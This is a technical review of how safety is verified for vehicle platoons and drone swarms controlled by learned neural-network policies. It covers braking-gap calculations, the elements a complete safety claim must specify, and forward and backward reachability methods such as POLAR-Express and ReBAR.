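# Verifying the Safety of Vehicle Platoons and Robot Swarms Controlled by Learned Policies

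## Learned platoon and swarm controllers, and what a safety claim about them must state

A vehicle platoon is a line of cars, trucks or rail pods that keep short gaps automatically, often by exchanging radio messages. Short gaps let a road carry more traffic, and trucks that drive close together meet less air resistance and burn less fuel. A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages without a central controller. Much of the research studies small drones. Proposed uses include search and rescue, surveillance and environmental monitoring.

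Every member of a platoon or swarm runs a controller, a program that turns sensor and radio data into a command such as an acceleration or a velocity, typically several times a second. Engineers have long written these programs by hand from the equations of motion. A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, whose mapping from observations to actions comes from training. It can cope with clutter, hidden neighbours and unreliable radio, for which good rules are hard to write. But its behaviour is determined by thousands of numerical weights, and reading them tells an engineer almost nothing about what the vehicle will do in situations that did not arise in training.

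Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets a stated requirement. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) use "formal verification" for the attempt to prove that an existing program satisfies a formal specification, which is a requirement written in a precise logical language. For vehicles, the closed loop must satisfy the specification, because collisions depend on how the vehicles move as well as on the network's output. The closed loop consists of the controller, the vehicles it moves and the observations it gets back.

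### What each vehicle observes and receives

A car with adaptive cruise control measures the distance and relative speed of the car in front by radar or camera. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds radio messages between cars, so a follower can learn that the car ahead is braking before the gap has visibly shrunk. Most versions keep a constant time gap, which means the desired distance is a standstill distance plus the speed multiplied by a fixed number of seconds. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) instead held a constant distance of less than 3 m between production cars pulling away from a standstill, as at a traffic light. Each car used messages only from the car directly ahead, partly because messages from a distant platoon leader are lost more often when other vehicles are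 in between.

Learned controllers can use information from more than the car ahead. In *DCT-MARL*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one for a simulated platoon of six vehicles. Each vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and a time stamp every 100 milliseconds. The receiver uses the time stamp to calculate the message's age, and its network takes in that age, the vehicle's own motion and its last command. A separate small network selects which senders' messages to use at each moment. The controller then outputs a commanded acceleration.

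The drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) use no radio. One drone, the leader, has the route. The others stay with the group and have no information about the destination or which drone is the leader. Each follower carries a laser scanner that detects its neighbours by the reflective tape on their sides. Its network receives seven numbers for the drone's own velocity and orientation, seven more for each of its nearest visible neighbours (up to six), and a 72-by-12 grid of distances to obstacles. The network outputs a three-dimensional velocity.

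In the survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a group decentralised if its members decide without communicating, distributed if they exchange messages, and centralised if one node decides for all. They warn that the literature uses "decentralised" and "distributed" interchangeably, so a reader has to check which messages a given method needs.

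### How training shapes a policy, and why a collision penalty is no guarantee

One way to train a policy is imitation. An existing controller, the expert, drives in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its commands match the expert's. The expert may use information that the network will lack later, such as exact positions. Choi and colleagues compared their swarm with an imitation method. To be fair to that method, they ran the expert itself instead of a trained copy, since even a perfect copy would inherit the expert's failures. The expert brought the whole swarm safely to its destination in 69 of 100 trials among pillars 5 m apart, and in 22 of 100 in a simulated forest.

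The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to favor actions that led to higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several vehicles learn at once. Often the training algorithm has access to every vehicle's observations and actions, but the finished policy can use only what its own vehicle observes and receives. Xu and colleagues trained for a million steps, and Choi and colleagues ran 512 simulated worlds in parallel for 500 million steps.

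Training accounts for safety through penalties in the reward. At every step, Xu and colleagues subtract the spacing error, the speed error, a small term for jerky acceleration, and ten times the shortfall in metres from a preset safe gap. A gap half a metre too short therefore lowers the reward by 5 points, as much as a spacing error of 5 m. In the drone swarm, a collision lowers the reward by 10 points and ends the episode. Training pushes up the expected total reward, so a policy that collides once in many thousand episodes may still outscore a more cautious one that loses a little on every step. States that never came up in training have had no influence on the policy's weights.

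Garg and colleagues note that, in theory, some finite collision penalty makes the optimal policy respect the safety constraint. But training does not necessarily find the optimal policy, and very large penalties make the reward so variable that the results get worse. Their survey also reports that methods with no safety violations for a few robots had violation rates above 3% in larger groups, with eight robots in one case and twenty in another. The drones' performance fell more steeply. With four followers, as in training, 97% of trials succeeded among pillars 5 m apart, but with ten followers and the same network weights, only 46% did. Not all of those failures are collisions, since a trial also fails if a drone leaves its altitude limits or the followers lose the leader. The flock of eleven is also about 4.6 m across, so it barely fits through a 5 m gap.

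### Four kinds of evidence

Papers in this field offer four kinds of evidence for safety claims, each about a different object.

A proof about the trained network takes its actual weights as input. For example, *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon* (2024) trains a small network that maps two numbers to one command, together with a second function that measures how far the whole platoon is from its desired formation. A verifier then checks that this measure always falls over a bounded region of states. If the check succeeds, the platoon returns to formation from any state in the certified region, under the paper's linear model of the vehicles. Vehicles could still collide on the way back, so ruling out collisions requires a separate condition. Any retraining changes the weights and requires a new check.

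A safety filter sits between the network and the vehicle and changes any proposed action that would break a safety condition. A proof about the filter applies whatever network is used, even an untrained one. Garg and colleagues compare several families of methods and rate this as the only one whose guarantees hold in practice as well as in theory. However, the method needs a known model of the vehicle, and they consider it an open problem to ensure that the filter always has a safe action available within the limits of the brakes and motors.

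A proof about a simplified model contains no network. Rashid, Siddique and Hasan (2018), in *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies*, proved stability theorems for platoon controllers with theorem-proving software, and used the theorems to derive monitors that detect a violation while a platoon runs. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, proved that small rail pods keep a minimum distance when another pod merges in front of them. The proof assumes that the pods are identical, obey an acceleration command at once and exchange messages perfectly. Such idealisation can matter in practice. An earlier controller by Massow and colleagues performed well in simulation, but on production cars it produced spacing errors of up to 2 m in extreme situations, which is most of the margin when the gap is under 3 m.

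The figures for the learned platoon and the drone swarm are test results, so they cover only the runs that testers carried out. Testers can also search deliberately for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. Finding a failure refutes the safety claim, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim.

A proof is stronger evidence than testing because it covers every state in some set, including states nobody thought to test. A method is sound if everything it declares safe is safe. Computing exactly what a group of vehicles can do is usually infeasible, so sound methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible outcome and some impossible ones.

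Suppose two cars 10 m apart always drive at the same speed as each other, somewhere between 20 and 22 m/s, so the gap stays at exactly 10 m. A crude method that treats the cars separately finds that each covers between 60 and 66 m in three seconds, and concludes that the gap is then between 4 and 16 m. This range contains the true gap, so the method is sound and validly proves that the cars do not touch. After six seconds, the same method gives a range from −2 to 22 m and raises a false alarm. False alarms waste effort and sometimes reduce performance, but they never hide a crash. Simulation, by contrast, can miss a real danger. Runs at 20, 21 and 22 m/s would all end with a gap of 10 m, but would not reveal a policy that misbehaves at 21.3 m/s.

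### How much gap is enough

The smallest safe gap between two vehicles follows from school mechanics, and it shows how much of a safety claim lies outside the network. Let both vehicles drive at speed v. The leader brakes at its full rate b_l and stops after v²/(2b_l). The follower drives on at speed v for a delay t, which lumps together sensing, radio, computing and the response of the brakes, and then brakes at b_f. It covers v·t + v²/(2b_f). The gap at the start must be at least the difference:

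smallest safe gap = v·t + (v²/2)(1/b_f − 1/b_l)

At 25 m/s, which is 90 km/h, the formula gives these values:

| Delay | Both brake at 6 m/s² | Leader 6 m/s², follower 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 12.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 22.9 m |

A difference of 1 m/s² between the brakes adds more than 10 m. Suppose the follower has the weaker brakes and a delay of 0.1 s, and starts 10 m behind the leader. Even if its policy commands full braking as soon as the delay has passed, which is the best it can do, the follower hits the leader at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s.

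The formula holds as long as the follower brakes no harder than the leader. The follower is then never slower than the leader, so the gap shrinks until both stop, and only their final positions matter. If the follower can brake harder, the formula can give a meaningless result. For a follower braking at 8 m/s², a leader braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s, it gives a required gap of about −21 m. The true requirement is about 7 cm, because the vehicles are closest when their speeds match, before they stop.

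For unequal speeds, *Longitudinal Control of Vehicles in Traffic Microsimulation* (2020) gives the general version, which calculates the leader's braking distance from the leader's own speed. Barkai and colleagues work out the case of equal brakes and no delay, and prove that their condition is exact, meaning that it excludes no state from which full braking would have kept the pods apart. A pod at 15 m/s behind one at 5 m/s, both with brakes of 5 m/s², needs 20 m on top of the standoff distance, whereas it would need nothing extra if their speeds were equal. A merging vehicle is therefore much more dangerous than a steady platoon.

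Both b_l and b_f depend on tyres, load, brake temperature and the road surface, not on the policy, and the follower has to rely on the value the leader claims. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016), which derives a minimum distance from worst-case delays and unequal brakes, explicitly assumes that the lead vehicle never decelerates more than its claimed capacity. If the leader in the table claims 6 m/s² but can brake at 8, the required gap at a delay of 0.1 s doubles from 12.9 to 25.9 m, so better brakes on the lead vehicle make the platoon less safe. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2025) reports the same tendency for simulated platoons with lossy radio, where a higher deceleration rate shortened the lead vehicle's stopping distance but also reduced the smallest gap between vehicles.

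The delay is also external to the network, since it depends on the radio channel and the brake hardware. Even with a correct proof about the whole network, an assessor could not tell whether the vehicles will collide without measurements of the brakes and delays. Simulation alone cannot replace those measurements. Xu and colleagues assume identical vehicles, which sets the term with the two braking rates to zero, so no number of runs under that assumption can reveal a crash caused by unequal brakes.

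The formula also limits the speeds at which the very short gaps of Massow and colleagues are safe. With braking rates of 6 and 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s, a gap of 3 m is enough only up to about 39 km/h. They confine their method to short platoons at low speeds.

### The parts of a complete claim

Others can check a safety claim only if it specifies the property, the number of vehicles, the starting states, the time horizon, the vehicle model, the sensing error, the message delay and the behaviour of outsiders. If a paper leaves one of these unspecified, a careful reader would take the claim to cover only the values used in the paper.

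The property needs the most care, because several different properties are called safety. The simplest is the absence of collisions, and a guaranteed minimum gap is stronger. String stability means that a disturbance stays bounded as it passes from vehicle to vehicle, however long the platoon is. It does not imply the absence of collisions. Barkai and colleagues point out that the constant time gap, the standard choice for string stability, is not safe under arbitrary manoeuvres. Completing the task is a separate property. Specialists distinguish safety, the requirement that something bad never happens, from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. When Choi and colleagues removed the reward for staying with the flock, the followers hovered where they had started while the leader flew off, and no trial succeeded.

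How the property was measured also matters. The drone study reports a "minimum separation" of 1.32 m for ten followers among dense pillars. This is the distance between the closest two drones at each moment, averaged over the whole flight and over 100 trials. Drones count as collided when their centres come within 0.4 m of each other, and the closest distance could have fallen below that at many moments even though it averaged 1.32 m.

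A safety claim applies only to the starting states and horizon it covers. A proof that assumes every vehicle starts in formation at equal speed doesn't cover how the vehicles get into formation, and a guarantee for the next ten seconds can hold even if a crash in the eleventh is already unavoidable. "Outsiders" covers everything that moves and does not run the policy, such as human drivers who cut in, pedestrians, or a leader under someone else's control. The table applies the list to two learned controllers and to the proof about rail pods.

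| Part | Xu and colleagues: test of a learned platoon | Choi and colleagues: test of a learned swarm | Barkai and colleagues: proof on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Small spacing and speed deviations; smooth acceleration | All drones reach the destination without collision | Gap never below a set distance |
| Number | Six | Five in training; three to eleven in simulation; five in the field | Any number |
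| Starting states | Not specified as a set | In training, a grid with 1.6 m spacing, clear of obstacles | Platoon in formation; merging pod at any permitted speed, if the gap is large enough |
| Horizon | Episodes of 600 control steps | Until arrival or failure | Unlimited |
| Vehicle model | Identical cars; acceleration lags behind the command, within ±3 m/s² | Simulated quadrotors; field flights with real ones | Identical pods; command takes effect at once |
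| Sensing error | None described | Random, with a standard deviation of 2 cm in position and 5 cm/s in speed | None |
| Message delay | Varying delay and lost messages, from a model of the radio channel | No messages; sensor data 0.1 to 0.2 s old | None |
| Outsiders | Lead car repeats trajectories recorded on a Californian highway | Fixed pillars, trees and rocks; leader with a conventional planner | Merging pod may brake or accelerate in any way within its limits |

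The columns do not give an overall ranking of the papers, because each entry is stronger in some respects and weaker in others. The proof establishes the strongest property and covers the widest range of behaviour by the vehicle in front, but it assumes perfect radio and actuators. The learned platoon was tested with realistic radio, but its two reported measures, stability and comfort, do not include the smallest gap between cars, so a reader cannot tell how close they came to touching. The swarm's field flights are the only entry with real air and sensors, but they consist of one flight in each of five places.

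### Why a group is harder than a single vehicle

The most obvious obstacle is the number of states to check. The platoon model of Xu and colleagues describes each car by three numbers (position, speed and acceleration), so it uses eighteen for all six cars. A method that divides the range of each number into ten pieces has a thousand cells to check for one car and a billion billion for the platoon. Some requirements, such as staying clear of a wall, avoid this growth because it is enough to check each vehicle separately. That is not enough for requirements on the distance between members, or for the requirement that the radio network stay connected, which in general depends on the positions of all members at once.

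The members also react to one another. An engineer verifying a single car can describe the surrounding traffic by bounds on its speed and braking. In a swarm, the neighbours run the same policy, so when one drone swerves, the others observe it and move, and the first drone then observes their movement. The effects of a small fault in the policy can travel round this feedback loop. Members may also join, leave or drop out of sensor range during operation, and Garg and colleagues ask that a guarantee still hold when they do.

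Each member also acts on incomplete information. In the drone swarm with ten followers and dense pillars, 26% of trials succeeded when each follower's network received data on five neighbours, 46% with six and 50% with ten. A proof about such a policy has to hold for every arrangement of the drones that produces the same observation, including those in which a neighbour missing from the observation is the one about to collide.

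The natural remedy is to break the group into small parts. A pairwise check examines two vehicles at a time and combines the results, but it can miss conflicts among three. For example, a drone that could dodge its left neighbour by moving right, and its right neighbour by moving left, has nowhere to go when both approach together. Platoons can be broken up more reliably because influence can run in one direction only, from front to back. Barkai and colleagues use this to extend their safety result to any number of pods. If the first pod behind the merging one is safe and never rolls backwards, the pod behind it stays safe, and so on down the line. The argument requires exact messages and followers that each depend only on the vehicle ahead. The learned platoon studied by Xu and colleagues doesn't meet the second requirement, because they found that their policy makes considerable use of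 messages from vehicles further back. Such messages may well improve the ride, but they let vehicles influence those ahead of them, so a proof for that platoon would have to treat all six vehicles together.

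## Computing every state the vehicles can reach before they are deployed

Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the vehicles can reach and checks whether it overlaps with the collision states. If it doesn't, the analysis has proved that the trained network avoids collisions when run in closed loop with the vehicles. Forward analysis follows the starting states through time, while backward analysis starts from the collision states and finds the states that lead to them. Forward analysis has handled larger groups than backward analysis, but it tends to fail on policies that make vehicles steer around one another, as most swarm policies do.

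### Pushing a set of states forward

Forward analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows only one. The set is usually a box, which is a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that most tools share. At each control step, the tool bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in the current set. It then applies the vehicle's equations of motion to the set and the range of commands to compute a new set containing every state the vehicle can reach up to the next control step. The tool repeats this until it reaches the time horizon. If none of the sets overlaps with the collision set, no run from the starting set collides within the horizon.

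Bounding the network's output is mostly arithmetic. Most of the networks in this work use ReLU neurons, which multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a constant, and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. When every input lies in a known range, the tool finds the largest possible sum by using the end of each range that makes the sum largest, and the smallest by using the opposite ends. It carries these limits from layer to layer until it has limits on the command.

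This simple version is sound but often far too loose. Suppose a follower's spacing error lies between −1 and 1 m, and its policy removes half of the error at every step. After one step, the true error lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m. A tool that uses only the range of the correction must allow for a 1 m error combined with a 0.5 m correction in the wrong direction, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 m. After five steps, the true error is at most about 3 cm, but the computed limit has grown to 7.6 m. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, explain that such a tool in effect treats the controller as an adversary, and so does not account for the benefit of the feedback.

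More precise tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. POLAR-Express, a tool by Wang and colleagues, represents each set by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's error. The polynomial preserves the relation between a large spacing error and a large correction, but computing with it takes longer as the number of state variables grows. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to bound several time steps. A tool can bound a single step and repeat the calculation, or it can chain together copies of the closed loop for all the steps and bound the whole chain at once. Repeating single steps keeps each calculation small, but if the sets are boxes, each step discards the relations between the state variables.

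### Why policies that avoid one another cause false alarms

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) gives a simple case in which forward analysis fails on a safe policy. A learned policy steers one simulated robot around a second, stationary robot. The first robot passes on one side or the other depending on where it starts, and it never touches the stationary robot in any of the simulated runs. But the forward sets in this method are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. The tool cannot verify the policy because a convex set that contains positions on both sides of the stationary robot also contains the positions in between, where that robot is.

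Cutting the starting box into smaller pieces helps, because most pieces then go to one side only. But a piece that straddles the dividing line between the two routes can still spread to both. The number of possible routes doubles with each encounter, so a robot that can pass each of five others on either side has 32.

This difficulty does not arise for a platoon in a single lane. A follower can only brake or accelerate, so its possible positions form one stretch of road, with no gap that a convex set would have to include.

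### Forward analysis of platoons

Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, analysed a platoon of nine vehicles, each controlled by a neural network. Each network has two hidden layers of 15 neurons and imitates model predictive control, a method that plans a short way ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Its inputs are the error in the distance to the vehicle ahead and the differences in speed and acceleration.

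Gates and colleagues solve a separate problem for each vehicle, using bounds on its own state and on that of the vehicle ahead, instead of treating the platoon as one system with 27 state variables, three for each vehicle. Their method took 21 seconds for five vehicles. An existing method applied to the whole platoon at once took 41,025 seconds, over eleven hours, and produced the same bounds. (Dong and colleagues describe the work as putting all vehicles into a single problem, but that was the baseline.) Gates and colleagues also applied their method beyond chains, to a power grid with four areas in which neighbouring areas influence each other in both directions.

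The platoon calculation covers five steps of 0.1 s. The vehicles start within 10 cm of the desired gap and within 0.05 m/s of 20 m/s, and then the target speed drops by 2 m/s. The resulting sets bound the distance error, so an assessor could rule out a collision by checking that the desired gap exceeds the largest possible shortfall. But the gap can't shrink much in half a second, whatever the policy does. The model limits acceleration and braking commands to 5 m/s², so even if one vehicle accelerated fully while the vehicle ahead braked fully, the gap would shrink by only about 1.3 m. Allowing for the 10 cm of initial error, any desired gap longer than about 1.4 m is therefore enough to exclude a collision within the horizon.

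Jafarpour and colleagues analysed the largest platoon, with 50 vehicles and 200 state variables. They derive equations of motion for the lower and upper limits of every state variable, so a single simulated run of a system with 400 variables encloses every possible run of the platoon. They offer a fast version and a slower one with tighter bounds, and compare both with two general tools, POLAR (the predecessor of POLAR-Express) and JuliaReach. The run times in seconds are:

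| Vehicles | Fast version | Tighter version | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach were slower even though their runs left out the small disturbances and the limit on acceleration, which made the problem easier. POLAR-Express handles ReLU networks faster than POLAR did, so the difference in speed may be smaller today.

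The 50-vehicle result is weaker evidence about learned control than it seems, because only the leader has a neural network. The others follow a fixed tracking law, which sets the acceleration in proportion to the errors in position and speed relative to the vehicle ahead. The tool therefore bounds only one network per time step, however long the platoon is. With fifty networks, the computing time would probably still be manageable, since the whole analysis of a single vehicle took 0.3 s, but this experiment doesn't show how quickly the bounds would loosen.

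The experiment also does not show that the vehicles stay apart. Jafarpour and colleagues report run times and, for nine vehicles, plot each vehicle's boxes beside a circular obstacle. They do not report checking the gaps between vehicles, which could be done by comparing neighbours' boxes at the same instant. In the longest platoon, some vehicles are too far away to reach the obstacle during the 1.5 s the analysis covers. The last of the 50 vehicles starts about 25 length units from the obstacle's edge, and its starting speed and acceleration limit allow it to travel less than 15 units in that time.

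The same paper does verify a gap between two cars. A car with a learned cruise controller starts between 79 and 100 m behind a slightly faster one. It must stay at least 10 m behind, plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to about 52 m at its starting speed. The tool took 0.4 seconds to prove that it does so for five seconds of driving.

### Working backward from the collision

Backward analysis is harder for neural networks because a network is built to compute outputs from inputs, and many inputs can produce the same command. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason most methods run forward. Dong and colleagues' method, ReBAR (relative backward reachability), gets around it by using an optimisation solver to search for the inputs.

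With several moving vehicles, a collision can happen anywhere, so working backward from every possible collision location would mark practically all states as dangerous. ReBAR therefore describes a pair of vehicles by their relative position p, which is one vehicle's position minus the other's. The collision set C is then a fixed shape around zero. In the main experiment, each robot has a radius of 0.5, and C is the square in which both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1.

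The backprojection set contains every relative position from which the two given policies can lead into C at the next step. It lies inside the backreachable set, which contains every relative position from which some allowed pair of commands leads into C, whether or not the policies would give those commands. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the safety comes from the policies and how much from the limits on the vehicles.

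The exact backprojection set can have a complicated shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each side of the polygon, the engineer chooses a direction a, and the solver deals with this problem:

minimise a·p(t) over all joint states in a region X, subject to p(t+1) lying in C

If the minimum is b, every dangerous relative position satisfies a·p ≥ b. For example, if a points to the right and b = −1.4, no relative position further left than −1.4 leads to a collision at the next step. Repeating the minimization for several directions gives the sides of the polygon. The constraints include the vehicle model, both networks and a bounded error in the measured positions.

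Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and in each mode its output is a linear function of its inputs. The solver can therefore represent the network exactly with linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable for each neuron whose mode is not already settled. ReBAR solves one such problem, called a mixed-integer linear program, for each side of the polygon.

ReBAR declares a pair "verified safe" if the polygon lies entirely inside C. The proof is by induction. If the vehicles are apart at some step, p is outside C and therefore outside the polygon, so the policies cannot bring them into collision at the next step. The vehicles are then still apart, and the same argument applies again. One calculation about a single step therefore covers an unlimited number of steps. The test also resolves the case of the stationary robot, for which the polygon lies inside C.

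A polygon that extends beyond C is still useful during operation. The system's current measurements give a range of possible relative positions, and the system checks whether that range overlaps the polygon. This check is a linear program, an easier kind of optimisation problem that does not include the network. If there is no overlap, the pair cannot collide at the next step. To give a longer warning time, ReBAR uses the polygon as the new target and goes back another step. Dong and colleagues did this for up to five steps, each of which took a similar amount of computation.

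### What ReBAR found

The main experiment uses two robots whose networks imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a hand-written method in which each robot picks a velocity that avoids colliding with the other. Dong and colleagues trained the networks on a million examples. Computing the polygon took 11.2 s on a desktop computer, and each check during operation took 1.4 ms.

The mean squared difference between network and teacher was 0.001, a typical error of about 0.03 in commands that range from −1 to 1, but ReBAR could not verify the pair safe everywhere. The polygon extends beyond the collision set, particularly where the second robot is to the lower right of the first. This is as one would expect, because the second robot's goal is to the upper left of the first robot's goal, and their paths cross. The average error can be low even if errors are large in the few states close to a collision,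 which are the ones that matter for safety.

Imitation error may not be the only cause. The analysis allows each measured coordinate to be wrong by up to 0.5, which is a robot's radius, and Dong and colleagues do not report whether the teacher would pass the same test with such poor measurements.

Dong and colleagues then tried the check on two uncertain starting positions. With the second robot somewhere to the lower right, the linear program showed that a collision was possible at the next step, and collisions did occur in simulations. With the second robot well to the left, the program ruled out a collision, and the simulations produced none. The polygon also enclosed all the dangerous positions found in two million random simulations, plus some extra area. Dong and colleagues describe this extra area as dangers that sampling missed. Some of it may be, but a convex polygon also fills in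 any dents in the true set of dangerous positions, so part of the extra area could be harmless.

Three conditions limit even a successful "verified safe".

The induction assumes that the vehicles are still in the region X at every step, but the test does not establish this. The proof does not cover a vehicle that leaves the region, so an assessor needs a separate argument that the vehicles stay inside.

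Time is also discrete, so the proof covers only the instants at which the controllers act. In the main experiment, relative positions of (−1.1, 0) at one step and (0, 1.1) at the next are both outside the collision square. But if the robots move in straight lines between those steps, their relative position passes through (−0.55, 0.55), where their centres are about 0.78 apart and their bodies overlap. Shorter time steps or a larger collision set would keep the proof from missing such collisions.

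The most serious limitation is with vehicles that cannot stop instantly. "Verified safe" requires that any two vehicles that are apart now stay apart, whatever their speeds within X. A car 1 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has not yet collided, but with brakes of 5 m/s² it needs a 10 m gap to match the speed of a steadily moving leader, so no policy could satisfy the condition if X includes that state. For cars, the collision set would have to depend on speed as well as position, in line with the braking formula in the previous section. The main experiment avoids this problem by using robots that adopt any commanded velocity immediately. Dong and colleagues also analysed a version with commanded accelerations, but they report only the run time of 9.7 s and do not say whether the pair was safe.

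### From pairs to a group

For larger groups, ReBAR checks every pair separately. As discussed in the previous section, pairwise checks can miss conflicts among three vehicles. The danger seems greater here because each network takes the state of the whole group as input, so a third robot can change how the first two behave.

The step from pairs to the group is still valid because the solver searches over joint states of the whole group. When it checks robots 1 and 2, it may place the other eight anywhere in X, so its result holds for every arrangement of them. If the drone caught between two approaching neighbours avoids one by hitting the other, the solver finds that arrangement when it checks the drone against the neighbour it hits. If all pairs pass, no pair collides at the next step, and the induction works for the group as it did for two robots. Each subproblem involves only the controllers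 of two robots, as Dong and colleagues write, but it must keep the positions of the others as unknowns. An implementation that left those positions out, or a two-robot proof reused for ten robots, would not show that the group avoids collisions.

The method is sound but can overestimate what the robots will do, because the solver may include arrangements of the other robots that would never occur, such as one on top of another. This makes the polygon larger. The proof also applies only to a fixed number of robots. If one drops out, the networks of the others lose part of their input, and someone has to define and verify what happens then.

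In the test with two to ten robots, each network had two layers of 20 neurons. Computing the polygon took between 200 and 322 s per pair, and the check during operation took up to 1.6 ms per pair. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so the preparation would take about four hours in sequence, or five to six minutes with enough computers to process all pairs at once. The size of the network affected the computing time more than the number of robots did. With two robots, the computation took 201 s with these networks, compared with 11 s for the pair in the main experiment. Going from two robots to ten increased the time per pair by only 60%. A pair of these networks has 80 hidden neurons, and at worst each one doubles the number of cases.

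Those run times show that the solver finishes, and the experiment also shows that its polygons cover the dangerous states found by sampling. Neither result shows whether learned policies can keep ten robots apart. Dong and colleagues state that they did not train the ten robots to avoid each other. The robots imitate a policy for steering through a fixed field of directions, and the plotted results include simulated collisions. The only pair that the paper reports as safe everywhere is the one that includes the stationary robot.

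### Progress since 2024

Dong and colleagues listed general vehicle dynamics, other kinds of neurons and decentralised observation as future work. Research on dynamics has advanced the most. ReBAR requires the next state to be a linear function of the current state and the command, which excludes cars that steer and drones that tilt. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute backward sets for nonlinear dynamics by enclosing each curved function between flat-sided pieces, which again turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. They report large improvements over earlier backward methods on their benchmarks.

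Their paper also distinguishes two kinds of backward set. When wind or other disturbances affect the vehicles, using the wrong kind would make the proof invalid. Proving that the vehicles avoid a collision requires all states that could lead to one under some disturbance, so an approximate set may include extra states but must not omit any. Proving that they reach a goal requires states that lead there under every disturbance, so an approximate set may omit some of these states but must not include any others.

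Akinwande and colleagues combine forward and backward analysis. Over ten steps, for example, the forward analysis can compute the states reachable in the first five, and the backward analysis those that may lead to a collision in the remaining five. If the two sets do not overlap, the vehicles are safe for all ten steps, and each calculation accumulates error over only five. The method treats the controlled system as a single block with one fully connected ReLU network that reads the full state. A pair of drones would have to be modeled as one system with twice as many variables, so the work on nonlinear dynamics does not by itself increase the number of vehicles that can be verified.

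The hardest example in the tool comparison by Wang and colleagues is a single drone with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. POLAR-Express needed about nine minutes to verify it, and none of the six other tools succeeded. Each additional drone would add another 12 variables. The platoon with 200 variables was feasible because each vehicle is modeled as little more than a point with limited acceleration.

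Partial observation has seen the least progress. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses uncertainty about the state, but Hamilton-Jacobi methods normally use a grid over all state variables, which grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Measurement noise is also easier to handle than a missing neighbour. In the drone swarm of Choi and colleagues from the previous section, each network takes up to 913 numbers as input, most of them distances to obstacles, and receives data on at most six neighbours. When another drone replaces one of the nearest six, part of the input changes abruptly, and a verifier has to consider every moment at which this could happen.

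Many swarm policies use graph neural networks, which can process messages from any number of neighbours. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) cites a result by Sälzer and Lange that no algorithm can decide the robustness and reachability of such a network in every case if a node can have any number of neighbours. An algorithm does exist if the number of neighbours has a fixed maximum. Designers who want a verifiable swarm policy therefore have a reason, besides limiting radio traffic, to cap the number of neighbours each robot listens to.

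Meanwhile, the policies have become more complex. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) presents robots that see only part of their surroundings, learn what messages to send, and generate their actions with a flow-matching model, a type of network related to image generators. The evidence that they avoid collisions comes from closed-loop simulation. None of the platoon and swarm proofs above covers learned messages or a generative policy. Gates and colleagues do cover a simple form of partial observation, in which each vehicle in the platoon receives data only from the vehicle ahead, which is always the same one.

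### Choosing a direction and reading the result

Forward analysis is the better choice if the starting states are known and close together, the horizon is short, and each vehicle reacts to only a few others, as in a platoon already in formation. It also handles nonlinear dynamics and larger networks better, and fast versions can run in flight from the vehicles' current positions.

Backward analysis suits robots that can pass each other on either side, and it does not require knowing where they will start. Its result can also hold for unlimited time, as in ReBAR when the polygon fits inside the collision set. Forward analysis normally covers only a fixed time horizon. Proofs in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control moving objects, can also cover unlimited time, but usually for a simpler controller. ReBAR's exact encoding is practical only for small networks,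 and the published method requires linear dynamics.

An overlap between the computed set and the collision set is usually inconclusive, so reporting it as a failure of the policy is a mistake. Wang and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: proved, disproved, unknown because the computed set was too large, and not finished because of a tool or system error. In their comparison of seven tools on the same learned cruise controller, four proved the property, in 3 seconds to 33 minutes, and three returned "unknown". The controller did satisfy the property, and the three inconclusive results came from looser bounds.

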